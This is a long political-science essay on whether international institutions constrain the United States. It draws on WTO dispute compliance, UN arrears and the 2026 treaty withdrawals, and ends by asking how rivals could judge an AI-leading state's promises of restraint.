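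## How far the United States obeyed trade rulings against it

WTO adjudicators have ruled against the United States dozens of times, whereas no court ruled on whether the invasion of Iraq was lawful. Researchers have checked how the United States responded to the WTO rulings, and these cases provide the best statistics on how a hegemon behaves after losing.

### From complaint to retaliation

A government that thinks another member has broken WTO rules must try to settle for at least 60 days before it can ask for a panel, usually of three former trade officials or academics. According to *Dispute Settlement Procedures under WTO*, a guide from Japan's trade ministry, the accused government can block this request only once. Until December 2019, either side could appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, whose seven members heard cases in groups of three. WTO members adopt a ruling automatically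 unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it.

The loser then has a "reasonable period", typically 12 to 15 months, to change its policy. If it does not, the winner can get permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's exports. Arbitrators limit the retaliation to the harm the policy is doing at the time, and the winner gets nothing for past harm, which gives the loser a good reason to delay. If an illegal American tariff costs South Korea $100 million a year and stays in force for three years, South Korea never recovers the $300 million.

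The United States had wanted a stronger trade court. In the 1980s it often punished trading partners on its own judgement, under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. In *Supplying Compliance*, Brewster and Chilton (2014) explain that Europe and Japan accepted binding rulings on condition that members stop punishing one another before the WTO had ruled. This is close to the bargain Ikenberry describes, since the United States gave up a power that other governments feared and got rules it could enforce. But Brewster and Chilton note that a country that loses a case can keep its illegal policy and accept retaliation.

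### Losses and compliance

*Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma 2026) counts 165 complaints against the United States from 1995 to September 2025, compared with 98 against the European Union and 53 against China. The United States lost most of the cases against it that reached a ruling, as nearly every member does. *U.S. "Wins" and "Losses" in WTO Disputes* (2020), a post on a trade-law blog, lists 84 adopted rulings in cases against the United States and reports that 72 of them, or 86 per cent, found at least one violation. The figure for all members was 89 per cent. Suing is expensive, so governments mostly bring cases they expect to win.

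The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR) instead classifies cases by whether the United States lost on the "core issue". USTR's *Snapshot of WTO Cases Involving the United States* (2021) lists 63 losses and 21 wins, a loss rate of 75 per cent. These classifications are debatable. For example, the list counts Antigua's original complaint about gambling as an American win, and the later case over whether Washington had complied with the ruling as a loss.

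Compliance is harder to count, and the studies define it differently. Brewster and Chilton relied on a Congressional Research Service list of cases in which the United States had not yet fully complied in early 2012. Kucik (2020), in *The Crisis in Geneva*, asked whether the losing government had reformed its policy and whether it had done so by the agreed deadline. Comerma's category of "resolved" complaints is much broader and includes settlements and withdrawn cases.

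| Study | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Brewster and Chilton | 37 disputes begun by the end of 2011 and lost on the core issue | 24 full compliance, 10 partial, 3 none |
| Kucik | 46 losses in disputes up to 2011 | 19 reforms on time, 8 late, 19 no reform |
| Comerma | 159 complaints, with or without a ruling | 73 resolved |

The first two studies suggest that the United States eventually complied in about three-fifths to two-thirds of the cases it lost. Brewster and Chilton's figure rises from 24 to 27 with the inclusion of three disputes that the United States settled shortly after their list was published. Even when it complied fully, it did so an average of 1,022 days after the original complaint.

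By Kucik's measure, the United States complied with 59 per cent of the rulings against it up to 2011, close to the average of 61 per cent for all WTO members and above the European Union's 47 per cent. It did not do noticeably worse than the rest, contrary to what realists would expect of the strongest state. But its compliance fell from 78 per cent in the WTO's first five years to 47 per cent between 2006 and 2011.

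### Steel, meat labels, cotton and gambling

In March 2002 President Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on steel for three years. The European Union and seven other members of the World Trade Organization complained, and its Appellate Body ruled against the United States in November 2003. The European Union was ready to put duties on about $2.2 billion of American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state Bush had won by 537 votes. He withdrew the tariffs less than a month after the ruling. American manufacturers that used steel had also been complaining about its price.

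Canada and Mexico objected in 2008 to an American law requiring shops to label meat with the country where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Meat packers had to keep foreign cattle separate, so many bought fewer. After losing in 2012, the United States issued a new rule that demanded more detail, and lost again. On 7 December 2015 arbitrators authorised retaliation worth about $1 billion a year. Congress repealed the requirement for beef and pork eleven days later, although the House of Representatives had already voted for repeal in June.

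Brazil won its case against American cotton subsidies in 2005, but Congress left most of them in place. In 2010 Brazil prepared to retaliate by up to $829 million, partly by suspending American patents and copyrights. The United States instead agreed to pay a Brazilian cotton fund $147 million a year, and ended the dispute in 2014 with a final payment of $300 million. Brewster and Chilton point out that American negotiators could use Congress's resistance to persuade Brazil to accept less than full compliance.

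Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, complained in 2003 that American laws shut out its gambling websites while allowing some domestic online betting on horse races. It won and asked for retaliation worth $3.4 billion a year, but arbitrators allowed $21 million. The United States said it would withdraw its promise to open the gambling market, and compensated the European Union, Japan and Canada with access to other service markets. Antigua received permission to suspend American copyrights but has never used it, and the United States has never changed its laws.

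### What made Washington comply

In these four disputes, the more retaliation the winner could threaten, the more it got. But in a larger sample, Brewster and Chilton found that the United States was no more likely to comply when the complaining country bought more of its exports and so could hurt it more. Their measure is crude, however, because it records a country's total imports from the United States, not the amount of retaliation it could lawfully impose in the dispute. In *Legalization and Compliance*, Kucik, Peritz and Puig (2022) report that WTO members in general comply more often when more trade is at stake.

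Brewster and Chilton found that the best predictor of U.S. compliance was whether Congress had to act. When it did, the United States was 42 to 63 percentage points more likely to fall short of full compliance, though this estimate is rough because only seven of the 37 cases required Congress to act. A president can withdraw an emergency tariff with a signature and has to face angry foreign leaders. Congress needs majorities in both houses, and its members may win votes by defying a foreign court.

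Congress did act on meat labels, and in 2004 it repealed a tax break for exporters after the European Union won the right to retaliate by $4 billion a year. In both cases, retaliation gave businesses with no interest in the original dispute a reason to lobby for compliance. Canada's list of targets in the meat-label dispute included wine, cherries, furniture and mattresses. Peritz's *Book and WTO Dispute Data* summarises related research, which found that states comply less when domestic industries have the political power to obstruct compliance.

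Brewster and Chilton also found that the United States took longer to comply when the complainant was a military ally, and that it treated democracies no better than other countries. These results fit poorly with Ikenberry's argument. Allies may have brought harder cases, but the study provides no evidence that the United States showed more respect for the legal rights of countries at the core of the American order.

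### The end of appeals

WTO members appoint the Appellate Body by consensus, so any one of them can block a candidate. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of a South Korean member in 2016, saying that he had decided questions the parties had not raised. The first Trump administration blocked every appointment. By 11 December 2019 only one member remained, and three are needed to hear a case.

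American officials complained that the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline, reviewed facts as well as law, treated its past decisions as binding, and created obligations that governments had never accepted. Their main example concerned zeroing, a way of calculating anti-dumping duties, extra tariffs on goods that a foreign firm sells for less abroad than at home. If a firm sells one batch in the United States for $10 below its home price and another for $10 above it, on average it is not dumping. American officials counted the second batch as zero, so they calculated an average dumping margin of $5.

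Kucik counts 16 complaints against zeroing, nearly all successful. The United States had a reasonable legal argument, because negotiators had failed to agree on zeroing in the early 1990s and the treaty tells panels to accept any permissible reading of its anti-dumping rules. But in 2008 the Appellate Body held that panels should follow its earlier decisions unless they had "cogent reasons" not to. Kucik and colleagues found that the United States complied with 18 per cent of anti-dumping rulings that extended an earlier decision to new ground, and 38 per cent of those that did not. They think extending decisions in this way provoked resistance. It may have, but American steel companies also valued the duties highly and would have fought to keep them however the judges reasoned.

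The legal complaints do not explain why Washington had to stop appeals altogether. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted instructions for the Appellate Body to meet its deadline, stay out of questions of fact and stop treating past rulings as binding. The United States rejected them, arguing that new wording would not help because the body had ignored the existing wording. The Biden administration continued the blockade.

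WTO members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending. A government that loses can therefore appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges, and the winner never gets permission to retaliate. This restores much of the veto that losers had under the GATT. WITA (2026), a Washington trade association, counts 31 such appeals "into the void" since late 2020. India had made one earlier, against a ruling the United States had won on Indian export subsidies. That was a loss for Washington, which by its own count had won 53 cases as a complainant and lost only 4.

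### The steel tariffs of 2018

In 2018 President Trump put tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, saying that imports threatened national security. In December 2022 WTO panels ruled against the tariffs in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The WTO's security exception covers measures taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations", and the panels held that a worldwide glut of steel was not such an emergency. The Biden administration replied that the WTO had no authority to second-guess a member's judgement of its own security, and refused to remove the tariffs. In January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members and so could not hear the case.

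Bush gave up his steel tariffs within a month of losing at the WTO in 2003, but some governments got relief from the steel tariffs imposed in 2018 without any ruling. Canada, Mexico and the European Union retaliated that year without waiting for the WTO's permission. Washington filed WTO complaints against several of the governments that retaliated, including the European Union and China. It lifted the tariffs on Canada and Mexico in 2019, when it also needed their support for a new North American trade agreement, and in 2021 it agreed to exempt a quota of European steel.

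### Constraint or convenience

The argument that WTO rulings constrained the United States rests on the WTO's first two decades. Members cannot choose which cases are brought against them, so the objection that states accept only easy obligations is weaker here than for most treaties. During that period, the United States complied about as often as countries that were much easier to punish, and Congress rewrote part of the tax code in response to rulings.

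Sceptics reply that Washington obeyed rulings only while doing so did it little harm. GAO's *World Trade Organization*, a 2000 report to Congress from its audit office, found that the changes the United States had made so far had no major policy or commercial impact, though the tax ruling could prove serious. Compliance fell once rulings threatened US anti-dumping duties, and the United States then shut down the appeals process.

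The United States did weigh the consequences of complying, as the sceptics say, but the rulings changed those consequences. The 2003 steel ruling allowed the Europeans to threaten duties lawfully as an election approached. Without it, the United States could have called those duties illegal and answered with more of its own, as it partly did in 2018. WTO rulings therefore constrained the United States for roughly two decades. But a single member could disable the procedure, and other governments did little to punish the United States when it did so.

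### The tariffs of 2025

In his second term Trump went much further. He declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to impose tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). The initial rates were 25 per cent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 per cent on most Chinese goods, and he later imposed at least 10 per cent on imports from nearly every country (Brantingham, Blodger and colleagues 2026, *The Supreme Court Update*).

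On their face, these tariffs broke two of the WTO's oldest rules. They exceeded the maximum rates the United States had promised, and they varied from country to country, although members are supposed to treat one another alike. The administration again said that no panel could review its national security decisions. Brazil, Canada and China filed complaints, but most governments negotiated. The European Union and Japan accepted tariffs of 15 per cent on most of their exports to avoid higher ones. Comerma counts only 9 complaints against the United States between 2021 and September 2025, compared with 32 in the previous five years, though the tariffs were now far larger.

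American importers challenged the tariffs in US courts, and on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the 1977 act does not let a president impose tariffs. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains that the act lets the president "regulate" imports, which the majority distinguished from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. The government's lawyers had cited Nixon's 1971 import surcharge as a precedent.

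Within hours Trump announced a new worldwide tariff, which took effect at 10 per cent. He based it on the section of the Trade Act of 1974 that Congress had passed after Nixon's surcharge, which limits such tariffs to 150 days. In June, ABC News' *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026) reported that an appeals court had let the government keep collecting the tariff while importers challenged it. The tariff ended on 24 July, after 150 days. A WTO committee was still discussing it with the United States, and according to WTO (2026), the committee closed its review in October because the tariff was no longer in force.

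### What each court could do

The Supreme Court stopped the emergency tariffs about ten months after the importers sued, much faster than the average American response to a WTO complaint. Private companies could bring the case, and the executive branch had to obey without any threat of retaliation. The judgment also affected more than $130 billion that the government had already collected, a kind of remedy the WTO has never been able to offer. By the middle of 2026, importers were in court over refunds.

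But the Supreme Court was protecting Congress's power to tax, not America's promises to other countries. WTO rulings are not enforceable in American courts, so if Congress had voted for the same tariffs, the importers would have lost. The refunds belong to American importers, not to the foreign companies that lost sales. The steel tariffs that WTO panels ruled against in 2022, which Trump raised to 50 per cent in 2025, survived because they rest on a different law.

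A domestic court can therefore restrain an American president more effectively than an international court can, but only within limits that Congress can change. This restraint protects foreign governments when Congress is more committed to open trade than the president is. In the WTO's first two decades, the president was usually more committed to open trade than Congress was, and presidents complied with rulings that Congress resisted.

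The United States still takes part in the WTO's procedures. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) reports on American progress in complying with a 2001 ruling on Japanese steel. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 Colombia and 131 other members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies. The United States refused, saying it had identified 56 occasions when the body had exceeded its powers.

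At the same meeting the United States objected to Brazil's request for a panel on new duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent. It had imposed them under Section 301, a law whose use Europe and Japan had hoped to restrain by agreeing to a stronger court in the 1990s. Brazil can get its panel by asking again, because the United States can object only once. If the panel rules for Brazil, the United States can still block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

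## Do institutions bind a leading state more tightly over time?

WTO rulings constrained the United States for about two decades, until Washington shut down the appeals process. Lock-in implies instead that constraints tighten with age. Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, made the best case for that idea in a 2002 exchange of letters with colleagues. He conceded that institutions are too weak to stop a major power once its leaders have decided to break the rules, but he thought they could change what those leaders wanted and were able to do long before that decision.

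### How institutions might change a strong state

Jervis described several slow effects, one of which is habit. Officials who handle many matters through an institution start to use it routinely for new ones, though he did not expect habit to matter much when vital interests were at stake.

Institutions can also create domestic supporters. The GATT lowered tariffs, trade grew, and more people at home came to favour open trade. The GATT also accustomed governments to a mild form of international judgement, which in Jervis's view prepared the way for the stronger WTO.

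Institutions also affect capabilities, and leaders can use only the tools they have. In Jervis's example from domestic institutions, the British, German and American armed forces disliked chemical weapons and neglected them between the wars, so their leaders had little reason to use them in the Second World War. Similarly, he argued that NATO met many of West Germany's needs for security and status, which is much of the reason Germany has no nuclear weapons today.

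He thought the most important effect might be socialisation, in which years of cooperation change what leaders want and think possible. In December 1981 Mikhail Suslov, the Soviet Communist Party's chief ideologue, argued against sending troops to Poland. He told his colleagues that Moscow had done so much work for peace that it was now impossible to change its position.

Most of these examples concern states other than the strongest one. Jervis admitted that American power and distance from other great powers let the United States resist much of this socialisation. He thought this partly explained why Schweller was more convincing than Ikenberry. The argument about capabilities applies much more to the allies than to the United States. NATO gave its European members reasons not to build forces that could fight without the United States, which always kept the ability to fight without them.

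### Schweller's test

Schweller answered that Jervis's argument was very hard to disprove, because whenever the United States broke a rule, Jervis could say that it would have broken more without institutions. Schweller proposed looking at the trend. If Jervis was right, states should depart from institutional rules less often over time, even as the hegemon's relative power declined. If they departed more often, and the hegemon was clearly in decline, then institutions' slow effects were weak or merely reflected the hegemon's power.

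It is unclear whether the United States has declined. UN dues give a rough measure of members' relative economic weight, because the UN sets them largely by national income. Bite (1995), in *U.N. Regular Budget Funding*, listed thirteen major contributors, the smallest of which paid about 1.5 per cent of the budget, and China was not among them. By 2026 China's share was 20 per cent and the American share 22, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026). But a ceiling on dues hides the American trend. Bite reported that the United States might have paid 28 to 30 per cent without the ceiling, instead of 25.

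At market exchange rates, the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, as it did in 1995. China's share has risen since then from about 2 per cent to roughly 17, and China has replaced Japan, an American ally, as the second-largest economy. The United States has therefore declined relative to its main rival but much less relative to the world, so the condition in Schweller's test is only partly met.

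### Unpaid dues since the 1980s

The UN Charter requires members to pay the dues the General Assembly assigns them. Washington had once held that every member must pay its full share, even for programmes it opposed. In 1983 Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador to the UN, told Congress that the obligation was "real, substantial, and serious" but "not absolute". Two years later Congress ordered the government to withhold a fifth of its dues until large contributors got more say over the budget.

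| End of year | American debt to the UN's regular budget | Debt in years of American dues |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $12 million | under 0.1 |
| 1989 | $365 million | 1.9 |
| 1994 | $248 million | 0.9 |
| 2009 | $294 million | 0.6 |
| 2025 | about $1.4 billion | 1.9 |

The first three debt figures come from Bite and the fourth from Global Policy Forum's *Regular Budget Assessment & Payments*. The National (2026) reported a debt of $2.196 billion in January 2026. The table excludes about $760 million of that, which was dues for the new year. The last column is approximate.

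The debt in 2025 was by far the largest in dollars, but relative to annual dues it was about the same as in 1989, when the Soviet bloc was collapsing and China's economy was still small. American arrears have therefore not grown steadily as China has caught up.

The United States also won a more favorable budget rule by withholding money it was obliged to pay the United Nations. In 1986 the General Assembly agreed to seek consensus on its budgets, and from 1988 it adopted them without a dissenting vote, which gave the United States more influence over spending.

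The UN had one effective penalty. A member whose arrears equal two years of dues loses its vote in the General Assembly, though not in the Security Council. GAO's *Status of U.S. Contributions and Arrears* (July 1999) estimated that the United States would owe $1,435 million by January 2000, more than the $1,282 million at which it would lose its vote. Congress authorised $819 million for arrears in 1999, on condition that the UN made reforms, and the UN later cut the American share of the regular budget from 25 to 22 per cent. This is one of the better examples of a rule making Washington do something it had been avoiding, but the rule worked through a penalty with a deadline rather than through the habits and changed preferences that Jervis described.

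### Treaties signed, rejected and abandoned

The record on treaties is just as uneven. The Senate approved the Genocide Convention in 1986 and the ban on chemical weapons in 1997, but rejected a ban on nuclear tests in 1999. In 2012 a convention on disability rights, modelled partly on American law, received 61 votes to 38, five short of the two-thirds it needed. Ten years later the Senate approved NATO membership for Finland and Sweden by 95 to 1.

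Presidents can usually leave agreements much more easily than they can join them. George W. Bush left a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and Trump left two arms control treaties in his first term. The United States quit UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, under Reagan and in both of Trump's terms. It returned under Bush in 2003 and Biden in 2023. It left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

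### The withdrawals of 2026

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists 31 UN bodies and 35 others, and states that his review of further findings continues. The United States also left the World Health Organization that month.

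The number 66 overstates the break in some ways. The list includes the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, the International Cotton Advisory Committee, and the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, which is a UN staff office that no country can join or leave. For UN bodies, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law".

Other items matter a great deal. The United States is to leave the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate approved and which underlies the Paris agreement. Lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin using the Senate's 1992 approval or would need a new two-thirds vote. The list also includes the International Law Commission, which drafts treaties for the UN, and the Global Counterterrorism Forum, which the United States helped found in 2011.

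Many of the 66 bodies did not exist in 1985, so a simple count of departures exaggerates the trend. But the United States had joined or supported them over four decades, under presidents of both parties, and that did not stop one president from ordering an exit in a single memorandum.

The UN itself, the IMF, the World Bank, the WTO and NATO are not on the list. CSIS's *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?* notes that the administration also planned to keep funding the agencies for nuclear safeguards, civil aviation, telecommunications, shipping and chemical weapons. The administration kept the institutions in which the United States had the most influence or from which it most clearly benefited.

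### Pressure on allies

Trump had repeatedly suggested that the United States might not defend allies that spent too little on their armed forces. At a summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO members agreed to raise defence and related spending to 5 per cent of national output by 2035. Washington had used its allies' fear of abandonment to get what it wanted, as it had during the Cold War.

The dispute over Greenland was more serious. Greenland is a self-governing territory of Denmark, a founding member of NATO. On 17 January 2026 Trump threatened Denmark and seven other European allies with tariffs, starting at 10 per cent, unless the United States could buy Greenland. Four days later he said he would not use force, and after meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, he dropped the tariff threat. By then share prices had fallen and European governments were discussing retaliation, so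 it is hard to say how much the alliance itself influenced his retreat. None of the cases in Schweller's original review involved an American claim to an ally's territory.

### An ally's verdict

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney (2026), retold a story by the Czech dissident Václav Havel in *Davos 2026*, his speech to the World Economic Forum during this dispute. In the story, a greengrocer under communism puts a party slogan in his window. He does not believe it but wants to avoid trouble, and the system lasts because all the other shopkeepers do the same.

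Carney said that countries like Canada had behaved in much the same way. They knew that "the strongest would exempt themselves when convenient" and that governments enforced trade rules unevenly. They kept quiet because American power provided open sea lanes, a stable financial system and collective security. He called the present change "a rupture, not a transition", because great powers were now using trade and finance to coerce the countries that depended on them.

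This is closer to hegemonic stability theory than to Ikenberry. Carney said only that the benefits had made Washington's exemptions tolerable, not that rules had once restrained it. Skidelsky (2026), in *On Mark Carney and the Fate of Liberal Economies*, similarly reads him as admitting that the rules had always depended on the United States. Carney also had a political reason to stress the break, because he was asking Canadians to pay for a new policy. Canada had signed twelve trade and security agreements in six months, reached new partnerships with China and Qatar, and planned to double its defence spending by the end of the decade. Yet he called Canada's commitment to NATO's Article 5 "unwavering".

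### What slowed the departures

Congress provided the firmest obstacles. A law of December 2023 forbids a president to withdraw the United States from NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Marco Rubio, later Trump's secretary of state, co-sponsored it. In December 2025 Congress also restricted cuts that would leave fewer than 76,000 American troops in Europe for more than 45 days. The administration can still make such a cut if it certifies to Congress that the cut is in the national interest.

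Congress was less effective with money. In Trump's first term it gave most UN bodies more than he had proposed. In 2025 it cancelled some UN funding at his request, but in February 2026 he signed a bipartisan bill that the Better World Campaign, which lobbies for the UN, welcomed for preserving American contributions. But Congress usually votes UN money in large sums and lets the executive decide how and when to spend it. According to the Associated Press's *US to pay $850 million of $5 billion owed to United Nations* (2026), the administration paid the UN nothing in 2025 and $160 million in February 2026.

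In August the administration told Congress it would pay $725 million towards the regular budget. The US debt to that budget fell by almost exactly this amount between the end of April and the end of September. The administration had been demanding reforms in return for payment, as Congress had in the 1980s and 1990s. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026) reports that the UN's 2026 budget was 15 per cent smaller than the previous one and would abolish about 2,900 posts.

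The old penalty may soon matter again, because the United States could be close to losing its vote in the General Assembly in January 2027. On 30 September it owed $4.26 billion, and two years of its dues for the regular budget and peacekeeping come to about $4.3 billion at current rates. This comparison is rough because the UN bills for peacekeeping at irregular times.

Officials did more to slow Trump in his first term than in his second. In *Fear* (2018), the journalist Bob Woodward reports that Gary Cohn, Trump's economic adviser, took a letter off the president's desk so that Trump would not sign it and end the trade agreement with South Korea. Trump later chose advisers less likely to resist him, and in July 2025 the State Department dismissed more than 1,300 employees. The habits and socialisation that Jervis describes exist mainly in people, many of whom a president can replace.

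NATO's survival is also weaker evidence for binding than it looks. Choi (2021) argues in *The Post-Power Shift Effectiveness of International Security Institutions* that a security institution best survives a change in the balance of power if it has only one great power and its rules mostly constrain the other members. A great power that grows stronger will challenge rules that limit it, but has no reason to challenge rules that limit only its partners. Choi's three cases are too few to prove this, but NATO fits the argument well. If he is right, NATO has lasted partly because its rules constrained the United States so little.

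### Power, presidents or delayed costs

Jervis's argument does badly on this test. After four decades of membership and habit, the United States withdrew from more international bodies in 2026 than in any earlier year, and pressed an ally to give up territory. His argument about domestic supporters also left out the opponents that an institution can create. Open trade, for example, produced voters who wanted less of it. The economist David Autor and three colleagues (2020) found in *Importing Political Polarization?* that American areas facing more competition from Chinese imports moved towards the Republicans in presidential elections.

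The result does not fully support Schweller either. If declining power explained the departures, the United States should not have reversed them between 2021 and 2024, when Biden rejoined the Paris agreement and UNESCO and cancelled Trump's first attempt to leave the World Health Organization. China had not become weaker. The timing fits changes of president much better, although a long decline could still have made voters more willing to elect a president who disliked the institutions. Schweller ends his letter by saying that a political process determines the national interest, which describes this record better than his test does.

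An ally that relies on an American promise faces more risk with each presidential election. Suppose it is deciding whether to forgo a weapon that would take twelve years to develop, so it needs the promise to hold for three presidential terms in a row. If each election has a 70 per cent chance of producing a president who will keep the promise, the chance that all three do is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. Even at 90 per cent per election, it is only about 73 per cent. An institution would have to raise those odds to be of much use to the ally, and one that a president can leave by memorandum raises them only a little.

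Some evidence supports Ikenberry's recent prediction that other members will keep the institutions going. United Nations officials reported in May 2026 that 106 members had paid their dues in full, the most at that time of year in two decades. But other members' loyalty does not show that the UN restrained Washington.

Defenders could also argue that the United States has yet to suffer the consequences of its recent departures. Canada's new agreements will take years to shift much trade, and European armies cannot quickly replace American forces. A president who leaves office in January 2029 may escape most of the consequences, much as Bush did after Iraq.

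The next president who favours these institutions will provide a better test. If that president rejoins them and pays the arrears, and a later one leaves again, restraint depends mainly on who governs. If even a sympathetic president stays out as China grows stronger, Schweller's explanation becomes more convincing. The argument that delayed consequences will restrain the United States holds only if allies continue to buy fewer American weapons, offer fewer bases and hold fewer dollars after relations improve, and if presidents of both parties become more careful about breaking promises as a result. Losing allies' cooperation does not restrain the United States unless it changes how presidents behave.

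## What remains for judging an AI leader's promises

American presidents have often broken promises when allies could do little about it. An AI leader, meaning a state far ahead of all others in advanced AI, might have even less to fear from breaking its promises. If it promised not to exploit its lead, other governments would have to decide whether to rely on that promise, build up their own strength, or try to stop the leader before it pulled further ahead.

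In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a very hard version of this problem, in which the United States develops AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks well before anyone else does. Some writers think this could give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lasting lead large enough to get its way against all rivals. A rival such as China might then fear for its survival as an independent state and attack while it still could, even at the risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade rivals that it would leave them alone. It would make this promise in its own interest, to avoid war. Ikenberry's bargain was with allies, who had less reason to fear the United States.

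### How a growing lead weakens a promise

Patell and Guest describe a power-shift problem. The promise has to hold after the leader has become much stronger, when it has more to gain from breaking its word and other states are less able to punish it. Its good behaviour today is weak evidence that it will keep the promise, because it still needs other countries. Penalties can also deter less as the leader grows richer. Forfeiting $100 billion would hurt the present American government, but might hardly matter to one whose economy AI had made many times larger.

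The promise-keeping condition from the realist case shows how quickly this can happen. In the earlier example, a state that valued next year at 90 per cent of this one (d = 0.9) and stood to lose cooperation worth 10 a year (c) would resist a gain (B) of up to 90. If AI makes the leader less dependent on others and c falls to 2, the limit drops to 18. A leader that would once have forgone a gain of 50 now breaks its promise, and the gain may also have risen to 200. If c falls to zero, the limit does too, and the leader keeps only the promises it would gain nothing by breaking.

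Patell and Guest call their other difficulty the type-shift problem. The people who made the promise may leave office or change their minds once domination becomes easy. Western Europeans already worried about the next American president in 1946. But no official has held the power that a decisive strategic advantage would bring, so even a long record of moderation is an uncertain guide to how a leader would use it.

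In their model, a rival compares the damage from a war now with the risk of losing its independence later. Suppose the war would do it 50 units of harm and subjugation would do it 500. It will stay at peace only if it thinks the chance of subjugation is at most 50/500, or 10 per cent. If two presidential elections fall within the period of American dominance, and each has a 10 per cent chance of producing a president who would exploit the lead, the combined risk is 19 per cent, so the rival would attack even if it completely trusted the president who made the promise.

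### Why reputation and past sacrifices prove little

A government that breaks a public promise may lose votes at home and trust abroad. Patell and Guest doubt that either loss would be large enough to make an AI leader keep its promises. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other governments can punish a breach only if they still have something to withhold afterwards. There would probably be some loss, since a leader might prefer being admired to ruling by fear. But an aggressive leader could protect its good reputation until it no longer needed one.

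The leader could instead try to prove its good faith by making a large sacrifice now. Suppose it would lose 50 in a war, and an aggressive leader expects to gain 100 from exploiting its lead. A restrained leader expects no such gain, so it will sacrifice up to 50 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader will sacrifice up to 150, because if its rivals believe it, it avoids the war and also gains the 100. It can therefore match any sacrifice a restrained leader would make.

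Von Stein thought that accepting the IMF's payments rules could reveal which governments meant to comply, because the others would find it too hard to qualify. That reasoning fails when the government with the worst intentions has the most to gain from being believed. The same problem limits what one can learn from the American troops in Europe. They were good evidence that the United States would not abandon its allies, since a government planning to leave would hardly have paid for them, but a government planning to dominate Europe might have paid for them gladly.

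A penalty that falls only on a leader that breaks its promise works even though rivals never learn what the leader really wanted. In the model, even an aggressive leader keeps its promise if the penalty is larger than the gain from exploiting its lead. But it is hard to find a penalty that is large enough and that the leader cannot escape once it is dominant.

### How uncertainty helps

Patell and Guest think restraint becomes much more feasible when rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is about to gain one, or whether it would use one to destroy other states.

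Suppose the rival puts a 50 per cent chance on each of three things, that the advantage is possible, that it is about to arrive, and that the United States is hostile. The chance of subjugation is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, just above the 10 per cent above which it would attack. A promise that lowers its estimate of American hostility from 50 to 40 per cent would be enough to prevent an attack. If the rival were sure that the advantage was possible and about to arrive, the promise would have to lower that estimate to 10 per cent. Rivals may also expect to catch up, in which case American restraint has to last only a few years and survive fewer elections.

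This makes modest promises more useful than they seem in the harder cases, but uncertainty about capabilities may not last. As the lead became obvious, promises that had been good enough would stop reassuring anyone. Secrecy could preserve some doubt, but it would also make rivals suspect that the United States was hiding more powerful systems.

### Questions to ask about a promise

The disputes over American conduct since 1945 suggest five questions for a government that has to judge an AI leader's promise:

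- *What will keeping it cost when the temptation is greatest?* Downs and colleagues warned that easy promises produce good records of compliance. A promise about AI should require the leader to give up something it would otherwise do, and to go on giving it up once its lead has grown.
- *Who can still impose a cost?* The threat of European tariffs helped to end Bush's steel duties in 2003, while nobody made the United States pay much for Guatemala. The answer has to name a state, court or legislature that would keep its influence after the leader had pulled ahead.
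- *Who is left outside?* The United States treated Western Europe with more restraint than it showed Central America. A promise to a rival or a few allies may offer nothing to everyone else.
- *Does domestic law back it?* The Supreme Court stopped Trump's emergency tariffs when trade agreements had not. But such protection is only as good as the law behind it, which the legislature can change.
- *Does it hold without a common enemy?* Fear of the Soviet Union gave the United States a reason to treat its allies well. An AI leader that no longer needed partners against anyone would lose that reason.

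A promise does not have to pass every test to be worth having. But if a leader can break it without losing anything, other governments are relying entirely on the leader's goodwill.

### The Shenzhen talks

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI", or super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. He added that such systems should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

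The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes no agreement on military AI, although it reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. It says Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. He had used similar language before, as Stan's (2026) report on his September talks with Trump was headlined *‘Always under human control’*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

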